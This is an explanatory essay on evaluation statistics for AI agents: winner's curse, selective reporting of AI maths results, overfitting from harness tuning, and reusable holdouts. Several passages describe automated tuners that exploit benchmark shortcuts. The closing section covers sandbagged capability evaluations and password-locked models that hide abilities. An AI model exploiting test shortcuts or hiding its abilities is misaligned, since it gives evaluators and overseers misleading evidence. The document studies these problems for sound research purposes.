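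Smaller benchmarks need larger corrections. On the 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, which are close to the refund agent's work, the correction lowered the best score among seven models from 84.2% to 82.0%. On the 50 airline tasks, it lowered the best score from 69.0% to 65.9%.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the top-ranked system's score was off by 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. The correction accounts only for chance in which tasks were drawn. It does not account for variation between runs, leaked answers, or private variants that a company tested but never submitted.

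### Demonstrations and the missing denominator

Xu and colleagues could correct the top score because the leaderboard also listed the systems that lost. A demonstration usually shows only successes. Suppose a company publishes three hard problems that its agent solved. The result is impressive if the agent tried only those three, but if it tried 60, it solved 5% of them. If it also made 20 attempts at each problem and a person kept only the successful ones, as few as 3 of 1,200 attempts may have succeeded, or 0.25%.

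To interpret the three successes, readers need to know how many problems the company tried and how many outputs were discarded. They also need to know who decided what counted as a solution, and whether they did so before seeing the outputs. These questions have come up repeatedly about AI results in mathematics.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Both models scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Willison noted at the time that Google's team seems to have taken part officially, while OpenAI's did not. OpenAI ran its own evaluation, in which three former medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score.

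The mathematician Terence Tao warned that month against comparing such results when the test conditions weren't clear. He imagined an olympiad team leader who gives the students several days, lets them work together, submits only their best answers, and quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough. Students who couldn't win bronze under the normal rules might then win gold. Tao said he would not comment on companies' self-reported results unless the methods had been disclosed before the competition. Some of his examples did not apply to OpenAI, which said its model had worked within the students' time limits and without tools. Silent withdrawal is harder to rule out, because a company that entered unofficially and failed would not have had to say so.

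Even under perfect conditions, the result would have given only a rough estimate of a success rate, since five successes in six give a 95% interval from about 36% to over 99%. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the problems also happened to be uninformative, because the five that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved before.

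### First Proof

In *First Proof* (February 2026), the mathematicians Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues tried to create a more informative test. They published ten questions from their own research that they had answered but never made public, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions. In their own preliminary tests, they gave each AI system one attempt per question. They had tried about 20 questions to choose the ten, partly to find the limits of what the models could do. They said the set was not yet a benchmark.

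OpenAI tried all ten First Proof problems with an unreleased model and published every proof, so readers knew how many problems it had attempted. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that at least five of the proofs were probably correct. The company first believed a sixth was also correct, but changed its mind after the official solutions came out.

The number of attempts behind each proof is less clear. OpenAI was still training the model during the test, so different proofs came from different versions. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented on them. For some problems, OpenAI published the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". It acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. The five proofs are good evidence of what the model and its staff could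 produce together in a week, but they don't give a success rate for the model working alone.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers ran themselves. They accepted only systems built on publicly available models, gave each system one attempt at ten new problems within 24 hours, and allowed no further interaction. At least two experts judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. The organisers committed to publishing every solution, the referees' reports, the costs and the records of each run.

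The four systems together solved 7 of the 10 problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one system solved it. This figure also involves selection, because it uses the best result for each problem. The selection made little difference here, since the best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. With only 10 problems, a score of 7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%. The organisers had also chosen problems that several public models failed in preliminary tests, which probably makes the score lower than it would be on research problems in general.

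Scientific American reported that in the February round, the companies' internal efforts far outperformed their public models. Without records of those efforts, outsiders can't tell how much of the lead came from better models and how much from extra attempts and human help.

### What a correct proof establishes

Picking one result from many attempts doesn't weaken a correct proof. In spring 2026 an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Nature reported. If every step of the proof follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, whether the system found the proof on its first attempt or its thousandth. Mathematicians can check the steps without knowing anything about the system.

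Checking has to be strict when there were many attempts. If a system writes 1,000 wrong proofs and a hurried referee accepts 1% of wrong proofs, about ten will pass. Proof assistants such as Lean, programs that check each logical step, almost remove this risk, as long as people confirm that the statement being checked is the theorem they meant. Viakhirev and colleagues checked all the theorems in their paper this way.

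A correct proof still gives very little information about how often the system succeeds. A system that proves a theorem in one attempt out of 1,000 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts. Lean can reject the failed attempts automatically, so they matter to someone who wants the proof only because of what they cost to run, but anyone who wants to know whether the system will solve the next problem needs to count them.

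## How tuning on the test tasks inflates a score

When developers pick the best of ten ready-made prompts, only luck inflates the winner's score. But most developers also do post-hoc tuning, in which they test a version, look at what went wrong, change the agent and test it again on the same tasks. Each change depends on earlier results, so information about the test tasks enters the agent, where it can raise the score on those tasks without helping on any others.

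Suppose the refund agent's makers read the records of its 20 failures and add rules to the prompt that fix 12 of them. Four of the fixes deal with problems that other customers will also have, such as dates written with the day first. The other eight help only with the requests in the test. One is a rule that "the blue one" means a kettle, which is what one customer in the test had bought. The agent now succeeds on 92 of the 100 old requests. On 100 new ones it would succeed about 84 times, up from about 80, because only the four general fixes would help.

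The makers have improved the agent's success rate by 4 percentage points but would report an improvement of 12. The usual 95% interval for 92 successes in 100 attempts is about 85% to 96%, which excludes the true rate of about 84%. If the makers fix the last eight failures in the same way, and one fix in three again helps with other requests, the agent will score 100% on the old requests and about 87% on new ones. The 87% estimate assumes that the narrow rules do no harm, which is optimistic if another customer uses "the blue one" to mean a different product.

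Some apparent fixes may also be luck. If the original agent's failures are halfway between fixed and random, about 8 of its 20 failures would succeed on a second run with no change to the prompt, and about 8 of its 80 successes would fail. If its makers added a useless rule and reran only the failures, the score could rise from 80% to 88%.

### How large the error can get

If the makers fix k versions in advance and score them on n test tasks, the largest error among the scores grows only slowly with k, roughly in proportion to √(log k / n), as in the winner's curse formula.

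When the makers choose each version based on earlier scores, the formula has to cover every version they could have reached, rather than only the k they tested. A score on 100 requests can take 101 values, from 0 to 100, and the makers might respond to each value with a different next version. After k scores, they could have reached up to 101^k versions. The logarithm of 101^k is k × log 101, so the error can grow like √(k / n), apart from a factor that hardly changes. Dwork and colleagues worked out the theory of this adaptive case in 2015.

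A deliberately silly strategy shows how this can happen. Suppose half of the 100 requests deserve a refund, and the makers create versions that approve or refuse each request by tossing a coin. Every version has a true success rate of 50%. The makers score k versions, reverse all the answers of any version that scored below half, and build a final version that follows the majority. These are the average results:

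| Coin-tossing versions scored | Best single version | Majority version | Either one on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 60% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 79% | 50% |
| 400 | 65% | 94% | 50% |

In this example, the scores alone were enough to reconstruct most of the right answers, without anyone looking at a single request. Real developers don't set out to do this, so √(k / n) is a worst case rather than a forecast. But they usually see much more than scores. A score with 101 possible values carries less than 7 bits of information, while the record of one failed run may fill many pages. Once developers read the records, the formula no longer sets a useful limit on the error.

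### Letting a program do the tuning

Developers can now automate this work with a process called harness evolution. A language model reads the records of an agent's runs, edits the agent's harness, tests the result and repeats, while the agent's own model stays the same. Because the process is automatic, researchers can run it many times and measure how much of the gain carries over to other tasks.

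In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies searched for better harnesses on the same benchmarks they used to report final scores. Wang, Zhu and colleagues split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. On the 34 test tasks, tuning raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average across the three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning.

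Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting, with edits that fitted the particular tasks. Their other results suggest that the tuning was weak rather than harmful. When they tuned and tested on all 89 tasks, the success rate in one attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so any inflation was small. A test on 34 tasks also can't rule out a real gain of a few percentage points, since one task is worth almost three points.

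They also tested what the same amount of computing would achieve without tuning. Five rounds of tuning give an agent five attempts at each task, so they gave the untuned agent five attempts too. When the agents had no access to the benchmark's tests and the model had to choose among its own five answers, the untuned agent scored 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the tuned harness and 68.2% for a single untuned attempt.

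The untuned agent scored 82.0% when it had five attempts and the tests were used to pick out a correct answer. The tuned harness scored 69.7% in a single attempt, but its pass@5 of 79.0% is the fairer comparison because it also allows five attempts. Much of the apparent improvement from the harness may come from extra attempts.

Tuning did help in long games. Wang and colleagues let an agent rewrite its own memory, tools and instructions while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. They compared it with an agent that kept a fixed harness and refined its play over the same number of actions. The average score on 25 games rose from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game, tr87, rose from 11.8 to 100. On five long games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.4 points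 and GPT-5.4 gained 3.9.

By design, these agents tuned on the same game they were scored on. The result is valid evidence of how well an agent performs when it has a long time to adapt to each new game, because the adapting is then part of the run. It doesn't show that a harness tuned on one game would help with another.

### Separating overfitting from real improvement

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to find out where the gains come from. They compared the starting harness and the tuned one with two further versions. One was the starting harness with as much computation as the tuned harness used, for instance ten attempts and a majority vote. The other was the tuned harness with its shortcuts switched off. An AI agent searched the harness for shortcuts, such as stored answers or rules that depend on how the benchmark's writers built it, and a person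 checked its proposals. The gain then splits into three parts:

overfitting = tuned score − tuned score without shortcuts

extra computation = starting score with added computation − starting score

remainder = tuned score without shortcuts − starting score with added computation

They applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning program, of which 21 showed a statistically significant gain on the tuning tasks. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, which leaves about a third. The averages differ so much between benchmarks that the overall figure depends heavily on the mix:

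| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

On ALFWorld, the tuning program had to improve an agent built on a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The agent's harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and its success rate on the tuning tasks rose from zero to 100%. The final harness never called the model. Instead, it used a table of 47 household objects and their locations, patterns for recognising the few phrasings the benchmark uses for chores, and fixed recipes, such as taking an object to the fridge if the chore was to cool it. It would therefore be wrong to report this score as the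 performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 tuning questions had an answer option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. Whenever this option appeared, it was the right answer. All three tuning programs found the pattern, and one instructed the agent to choose that option without solving the problem.

Testing on other questions from the same benchmark doesn't expose a shortcut like this, because it works on many of those questions too. With one tuned harness, the small Qwen model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60% would make it look successful on new tasks. The ALFWorld harnesses also did very well on held-out chores.

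Subtler shortcuts can depend on formatting. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tuned a harness for software repairs, then changed the formatting of the bug reports and the order of fields in the tools' output without changing the tasks. On 21 held-out tasks, the gain over the starting harness fell from 8.6 points to 3.8. With five runs per task, that means four extra successes instead of nine, so the evidence is suggestive at best. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a rule that looks for the order number on the second line of the message. The rule would work on every test request but stop working if the company redesigned its contact form and the number moved.

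Ding and colleagues describe the remainder in their calculation as an upper limit on real improvement, because some shortcuts may go undetected. In two of the software combinations, they attributed the whole gain to the remainder, but the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Outside ALFWorld, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the gain on the tuning tasks in 13 of 15 combinations, and less than half as large in 8.

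### Gains that carried over

Gains from tuning sometimes carry over to new tasks. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the tuning program could try a draft edit to the harness on tuning tasks before adopting it, and it counted a task as fixed only if the agent passed twice. The researchers used 110 software tasks for tuning and 50 for choosing the harness. On 108 tasks from a later month, the success rate rose from 34% to 42.3%. On still newer tasks, most of them in other programming languages, their best harness scored 37.7% and the strongest rival scored 29.3%.

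Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave the tuning agent new tasks from five benchmarks each round, so it never tuned on the same task twice. Harnesses written by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 5 points on held-out tasks, and three repetitions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of each other. A smaller GLM model gained less than 2 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting score. Xu also limited how many lines of code the agent could add per round, because early attempts without a limit filled the harness with patterns that applied only to individual tasks.

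A ban on task-specific edits has had mixed results. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rejected any edit that mentioned a particular task, and raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 66%, with gains on held-out tasks too. When Zhu and colleagues tried the method on questions about government financial documents, the tuned harness scored 64% on held-out questions and the untuned one scored 68%. The difference is well within the noise, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

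How much tuning improves a harness seems to depend heavily on how good the harness was to begin with. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had five language models tune harnesses for four benchmarks, then scored the results on test tasks the models could not see. They measured the share of the possible improvement each run achieved, so going from 40% to 70% counts as half. On GAIA, the average was 31% from a starting harness that didn't work at all, 16% from one that scored 47.5%, and 2% from one that scored 59.6%. Terminal-Bench showed the same pattern. Fixing a bad harness mostly means adding things that every task needs, while the remaining failures of a good one are more likely to have separate causes. An agent that already handles 80% of refunds is probably closer to the second case.

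Even in this experiment, the scores available during tuning tended to be higher than those on the hidden test. The tuning models had access to full records for one group of tasks but received only an overall score for a second group, which they used to choose their final harness. In 115 of 162 runs, the final harness scored lower on the hidden test than the best score on the second group. If tuning and selection had not inflated that score, and the second group and the hidden test were equally hard, this should have happened in about 81 runs. Ursekar and colleagues caution that they can't separate overfitting from a mismatch between these two sets of tasks, since harder test tasks would lower the hidden test score of every run on that benchmark.

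The refund agent's makers would have the same problem. If the tuned agent scores 92% on the old requests and 84% on new ones, the new requests may be harder. Running the untuned agent on the new requests too would help to settle this. If it scores about 80% there, as it did on the old requests, the two sets are about equally hard and the tuning adds only 4 points. If it scores 72%, the tuning still adds the full 12 points.

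### Why image benchmarks survived years of reuse

The best evidence that tuning on a test may do little harm comes from image recognition. For almost a decade, researchers competed on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and often adjusted their models directly on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt both test sets from the same sources, following the original collection and labelling instructions as closely as they could. They tested a wide range of published models on the new images.

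Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random choice of images could explain only about one point of the drop. The rest could have fallen because years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, or because the new images were harder.

The later models lost less accuracy than the earlier ones, although their designers had built on more rounds of results from the same images. If tuning had caused the drop, the later models should have lost more. On CIFAR-10, an older model fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best recent one fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. The order of the models hardly changed on either collection, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original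 ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that small differences in how people had selected the images caused the drop.

During a contest on the website Kaggle, entrants see their scores on one set of data, and a second set, used once, decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the rankings from the two sets in over a hundred contests and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

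A leaderboard can limit overfitting by controlling what it reveals. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2017) proved a tighter limit on the error of one such scheme. Image researchers had no such protection because they could download the test sets and use them freely, which is why Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that benchmarks worked because people used them mainly to rank models, and rankings hold up much better than scores. A test set that is a little too easy raises every model's accuracy but needn't change their ranking. The most striking evidence is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size. When they trained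 the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This explains what benchmarks can be good for, but not fully why so much reuse did so little damage. Hardt says that the field got away with it "mostly by sheer luck", and doubts that the luck will hold for language models. One model may have been trained on more test-like material than another, so a worse model can score higher. On benchmarks that combine many kinds of task, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the top models.

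### Whether agents are a similar case

Agent developers test on far fewer examples. The rebuilt ImageNet test had 10,000 images and the original had more, whereas Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks and the refund test has 100. A narrow rule that fixes a single task can therefore raise an agent's score by a full point, while the same gain on ImageNet would take at least a hundred such rules.

Image researchers also made different kinds of changes than agent developers do. They mostly altered a model's general design and let it learn the details from separate training images. A new arrangement of layers has no obvious place to store the label of a particular test image, whereas an agent developer can read a failed run and write the missing fact into the prompt. I therefore expect more overfitting in agents than in image classifiers, and the ALFWorld and LiveMath results are consistent with this.

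Rankings of tuned agents can also reverse when shortcuts are removed from the tasks. Zhu and colleagues built a set of artificial bookkeeping tasks with planted shortcuts and compared several ways of tuning a harness. A method called HarnessEvolve scored 93.6%, and their own method scored 87.2%. Without the shortcuts, HarnessEvolve scored 18.3% and their method scored 38.3%. Because they planted the shortcuts themselves, the result doesn't show that such reversals are common.

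HarnessOpt-Bench gives Hardt's view some support. When Ursekar and colleagues moved the finished harnesses to models not used in the tuning, the clear differences between the tuning models remained, although every harness lost part of its gain on three of the four benchmarks. The ranking held while the gains shrank, much as in the ImageNet experiment. However, all the tuning models had worked under the same rules, and the ranking came from hidden test tasks. Companies that tune as much as they like and report scores on public tasks meet neither condition.

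A stable ranking would help a buyer choose between two refund agents, but it wouldn't help the makers show that their agent succeeds 99% of the time, because that claim depends on the score itself. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the model that had ranked first was still among the top three, but it made about 28 errors per hundred images instead of 17.

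## Keeping the tasks used for tuning apart from the tasks used for testing

The refund agent's makers have read the records of their 100 requests and rewritten the prompt to fix the failures, so they can no longer use those requests to measure how well the agent handles new ones. They can still use them for further tuning, but they need to test the agent on other requests that have had no influence on it.

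### Dividing the tasks

The standard procedure uses three sets of tasks:

1. Group the requests by source. Requests from one template, one customer or one incident, such as fifty complaints about the same cancelled concert, belong in one group.
2. Assign whole groups at random to a tuning set, a choosing set and a test set.
3. Tune on the tuning set, reading as many records as is useful.
4. Run the most promising versions on the choosing set and pick one by its score.
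5. Freeze the whole configuration, and the grader too.
6. Test the frozen agent once on the test set and report that score.

Grouping similar requests matters because a random split of individual requests puts near-copies in both the tuning set and the test set. Suppose the makers wrote 100 requests from 20 templates, five from each, and put a random half in the tuning set. About 94% of the test requests would then share a template with at least one tuning request, and a rule that helps with only one template would raise the test score too.

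Picking the best version on one set of tasks (the choosing set) and reporting its score on another (the test set) prevents the winner's curse from inflating the reported score. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 80%, the version that scores highest on the choosing set will usually score above 80% there, but its score on the test set will average 80%.

The size of the test set depends on the claim. For the 99% claim, the makers need at least 299 test requests, which should come from as many different sources as possible. If that leaves too few requests for tuning, they have to collect more or make a weaker claim. Testing "once" means running one planned test, which can include several runs of each request.

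### When the final test disappoints

Suppose the frozen agent scores 84% on the test set, but its makers had hoped for 90%. They can publish that score or keep improving the agent. If they read the failures and change the prompt, the test set becomes part of the tuning set, and they need new requests to test the next version.

Even if developers use new requests for every test, they can't repeat the test until the agent passes. If passing means handling 299 requests without a failure, an agent with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of passing. If its developers keep adding rules that don't improve it and test it on five fresh sets, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once. They should therefore publish every test, or decide at the start how many they will allow and make each one stricter. With five tests allowed, each would need to require 459 successes in a row to keep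 the agent's overall chance of passing at about 5%.

### How test tasks leak

Test tasks can influence an agent without anyone meaning to tune on them. A developer who has read the test records will remember them when writing the next prompt. An AI agent that edits the harness may be able to open the folder that holds the test tasks. Developers may also use the test score to decide when to stop tuning.

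The model's training data may also contain the test tasks. METR recommends removing documents with solutions from the training data. It also asks evaluators to collect specific evidence before they dismiss a high score as memorised, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution. A program that works as first written is another sign of memorisation if the task normally takes rounds of debugging.

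Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much a seemingly careful use of test data can inflate a score. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. Their simulated analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the training half, kept only those that also correlated in the held-out half, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both halves, although its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random.

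The refund agent's makers would do something similar if they kept a new rule only when it helped on both the tuning set and the test set. Together, these checks would fit the agent to chance patterns in the test set, even though each one looks like a precaution. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and checking, would not have solved the problem.

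### Testing the tuning procedure

Tuning is a legitimate way to improve an agent, and customers will use the tuned version. Many companies tune again whenever they change the model or the refund policy, so a score for one frozen prompt soon applies to a version they no longer use. They may care more about how well an agent will do on new requests, on average, if they run the same tuning program with the same budget and deploy whatever it returns.

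Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish this question from how well the winning candidate appeared to perform, and propose a method, SIREN, that partly answers it. After tuning, evaluators freeze a shortlist of candidates, such as ten prompts, and take a pool of tasks that the tuning did not use. They split the pool at random, use one half to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and calculate the weighted score on the other half. They repeat this with new splits and average the results. Over many splits, most tasks are used for both weighting and scoring, but never for both in the same split.

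In a simulation with 500 questions, every candidate had the same true success rate of about 60%. The researchers compared SIREN with the common practice of reporting the best candidate's score on the questions used to pick it:

| Candidates tried | Error of best-of reporting | Error of SIREN | Best-of score beats an equally good system with three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.5 points | −0.2 | 48% of trials |
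| 5 | +2.3 | 0.0 | 62% |
| 10 | +3.1 | +0.1 | 76% |
| 20 | +3.7 | +0.1 | 86% |
| 50 | +4.0 | −0.3 | 94% |

A team that tries 50 candidates will therefore almost always appear to beat an equally good team that tries three.

SIREN's results for real models are harder to interpret because they describe an unusual way of choosing among candidates. At the setting used in the main experiments, a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the estimate is close to a plain average of the shortlist. In one test on mathematics questions, SIREN gave the tuned version of the model Qwen2.5-7B a score of 21.3%. Picking the best candidate on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half gave 32.3% over ten splits, while the untuned prompt scored 32.5%. A company that deploys its best prompt should therefore conclude that tuning made almost no difference,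 not that it lowered the score by 11 points.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with the quantity it was meant to measure, across 176 combinations of model, subject, tuning program and budget. The average error was 0.22 points for best-of reporting and 0.24 for SIREN. The winner's curse was small here, probably because the shortlists had at most ten candidates and the pools had more than 1,000 questions.

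The proof that SIREN's confidence intervals are valid depends on the gradual weights. In a simulation with two nearly equal candidates, the simpler rule of always picking the higher scorer gave 95% intervals that contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time.

The proof also assumes that the search is finished and the shortlist is fixed. It doesn't account for the fact that the tuning program might produce a different shortlist on another run. Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended search to future work. To learn how well the whole procedure works, the refund agent's makers would have to rerun the tuning on several fresh samples of requests and test each result. SIREN also can't correct for a poor grader or an unrepresentative pool.

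### Rationing feedback from a reused test

New test tasks are expensive to create, so researchers have looked for ways to use one test set many times. These methods limit what developers learn from each use.

Dwork and colleagues give a simple argument for why it helps to limit what developers learn from the test. If everything they have learned from it fits into k bits, it can have led them to at most 2^k different versions of the system. The chance that the test gives a misleading result for the next version is then at most 2^k times what it would be for a version they had fixed in advance. An overall score on 100 requests has 101 possible values, so seeing one such score multiplies the chance by up to 101.

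Makers learn much less from a bare "fail". Suppose an outside tester holds 299 requests and tells the makers only whether the agent handled all of them, and the makers stop at the first pass. Every earlier answer is "fail", so the makers can't use the answers to find versions that suit these particular requests. If they submit five versions with true success rates of 99% or lower, the chance that any of them passes is at most about 25%. With five fresh test sets it would be up to 23%, so reusing one set adds little risk and saves almost 1,200 requests. The drawback is that the makers don't find out what went wrong.

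The reusable holdout, an algorithm that Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout, gives more feedback. Developers can study the tuning set freely, but only the algorithm can read the held-out set. It compares each submitted version's scores on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the tuning score, which the developers already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops returning scores. It also adds noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to learn about the held-out set by probing.

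Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels. When the researchers made 20 of the 10,000 numbers weakly informative, their analyst could still build a good classifier using Thresholdout.

The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than agent developers have. The theorem requires more than five million held-out tasks to answer 100 queries to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser ones, but it still had 10,000 held-out examples, far more than SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench contains.

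*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a scheme for competition leaderboards in which a team's displayed score changes only when a new submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. In the version meant for practical use, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

Suppose a new version of the refund agent fixes five of 100 requests and breaks none. The margin is 2.2 points, so the makers see their gain of 5 points. If the new version instead fixes 15 and breaks 10, the gain is still 5 points, but the margin is also 5 points. Because the gain doesn't exceed the margin, the makers see the old score and can't build on what may be luck.

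The Ladder also defeats the strategy of combining coin-tossing versions that scored above half. Each new record raises the score that the next version must beat, so only about log k of k random versions set a record, and the others reveal almost nothing. When Blum and Hardt tried the strategy on 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard soon displayed scores far better than the true ones, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance.

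They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had, so the scheme would have made little difference to the entrants.

For k submissions and n test tasks, the proven upper bound on the Ladder's error is proportional to (log k ÷ n)^(1/3), which grows much more slowly with k than the √(k ÷ n) of an ordinary leaderboard. But with 100 tasks and 400 submissions, the bound is about 39 percentage points before any constant factor, which is too loose to be useful.

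The guarantee also assumes each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. A company that submits many variants under different names would get around the limit.

Blum and Hardt suggest that some developers follow the Ladder without knowing it. If they use the test only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the last, they learn about as little from it as they would under the Ladder. This may partly explain why years of reuse did so little damage to image benchmarks. It doesn't apply to agent developers who read failed runs, because they learn more from the test.

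### Hidden tests and new tasks

Rationing works best when someone other than the developer holds the tasks. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, with a road map dated 24 July. Organisations with private data supply a dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

The programme began with results from one model on three tests. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, these involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST eventually wants to run hundreds of tests. For now, its *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

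Hidden tests also have weaknesses. Outsiders can't check the tasks for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. A public leaderboard gives feedback, so developers who submit often can still overfit to the hidden tasks. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every task the first time the test is run, and secrecy then depends on an agreement not to keep or study the requests.

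Testing on tasks that did not exist when the makers froze the system avoids most of these problems. If the refund agent's makers freeze it on 31 October and test it on requests that arrive in November, nobody can have tuned or trained it on those requests. The unpublished problems in First Proof gave similar protection.

Testing on later requests also preserves the natural amount of repetition. If a third of November's customers have the same problems as October's, even narrow fixes will help them, and a split by source would make the agent look worse than it will be in use. A split by source better shows how the agent handles unfamiliar requests. But the makers' claim was about the requests that reach their chat this quarter, so a random sample of those requests tests it better.

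New tasks take work because someone has to determine the right outcome for each. They may be harder or easier than the old ones, for example when holiday returns begin, so the makers should run the previous version of the system on them too.

### Claims that a system cannot do something

The safeguards so far protect against scores that are too high. But a developer who wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network unaided, is tempted to aim for a low score, and can get one by putting little effort into the test. Anyone who relied on Claude Opus 4.5's first CORE-Bench score, before the change of harness, would have badly underestimated the model.

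The arithmetic is the same for claims of reliability and claims of inability. If an agent fails a task 299 times in a row, its success probability is below 1%, with 95% confidence. But this result applies only to the configuration the evaluators tested. A reliability claim concerns one configuration, which the makers can choose and freeze, while a claim of inability covers every configuration that other people might build, including users who try thousands of prompts and thieves who train a stolen model further. Evaluators must therefore search hard for a strong configuration, then give reasons to think that nobody else would find a much better one.

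METR's 2024 protocol makes this search a formal step called elicitation. Evaluators first improve the model's prompts, tools and training on development tasks, which can be public. They then test the improved model on tasks that are not public. The model's computing budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it. Evaluators should keep improving the model until another team could not quickly and predictably raise its test score.

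Under METR's guidelines for elicitation, evaluators handle failures differently depending on their cause. They fix spurious failures, such as crashes, even in the final test. They try to fix "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, on the development tasks, but leave any that remain in the test. Some failures have fixes that help on one kind of task and hurt on another, as when careful checking uses up the budget. Evaluators can either correct these failures in the test or work on them only during development. They may stop developing once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every major type of other failure, or if they have addressed the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing.

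Separate test tasks still matter, but the risks are different. Tuning on the test tasks would make the model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of safety but might lead a developer to withhold a harmless model. Overfitting to the development tasks is more dangerous, because narrow rules can make the agent worse at the test tasks, hiding an ability it has. METR therefore treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign, and suggests also testing an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks.

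If a score falls after evaluators drop or repeat some runs, METR regards this as evidence of gaming, but for the refund agent a rise would be suspicious.

Evaluators can test the elicitation procedure by applying it to a model whose abilities they already know. One option METR mentions is a "password-locked" model, trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure doesn't bring out the hidden ability, it could also miss abilities in the model under test.

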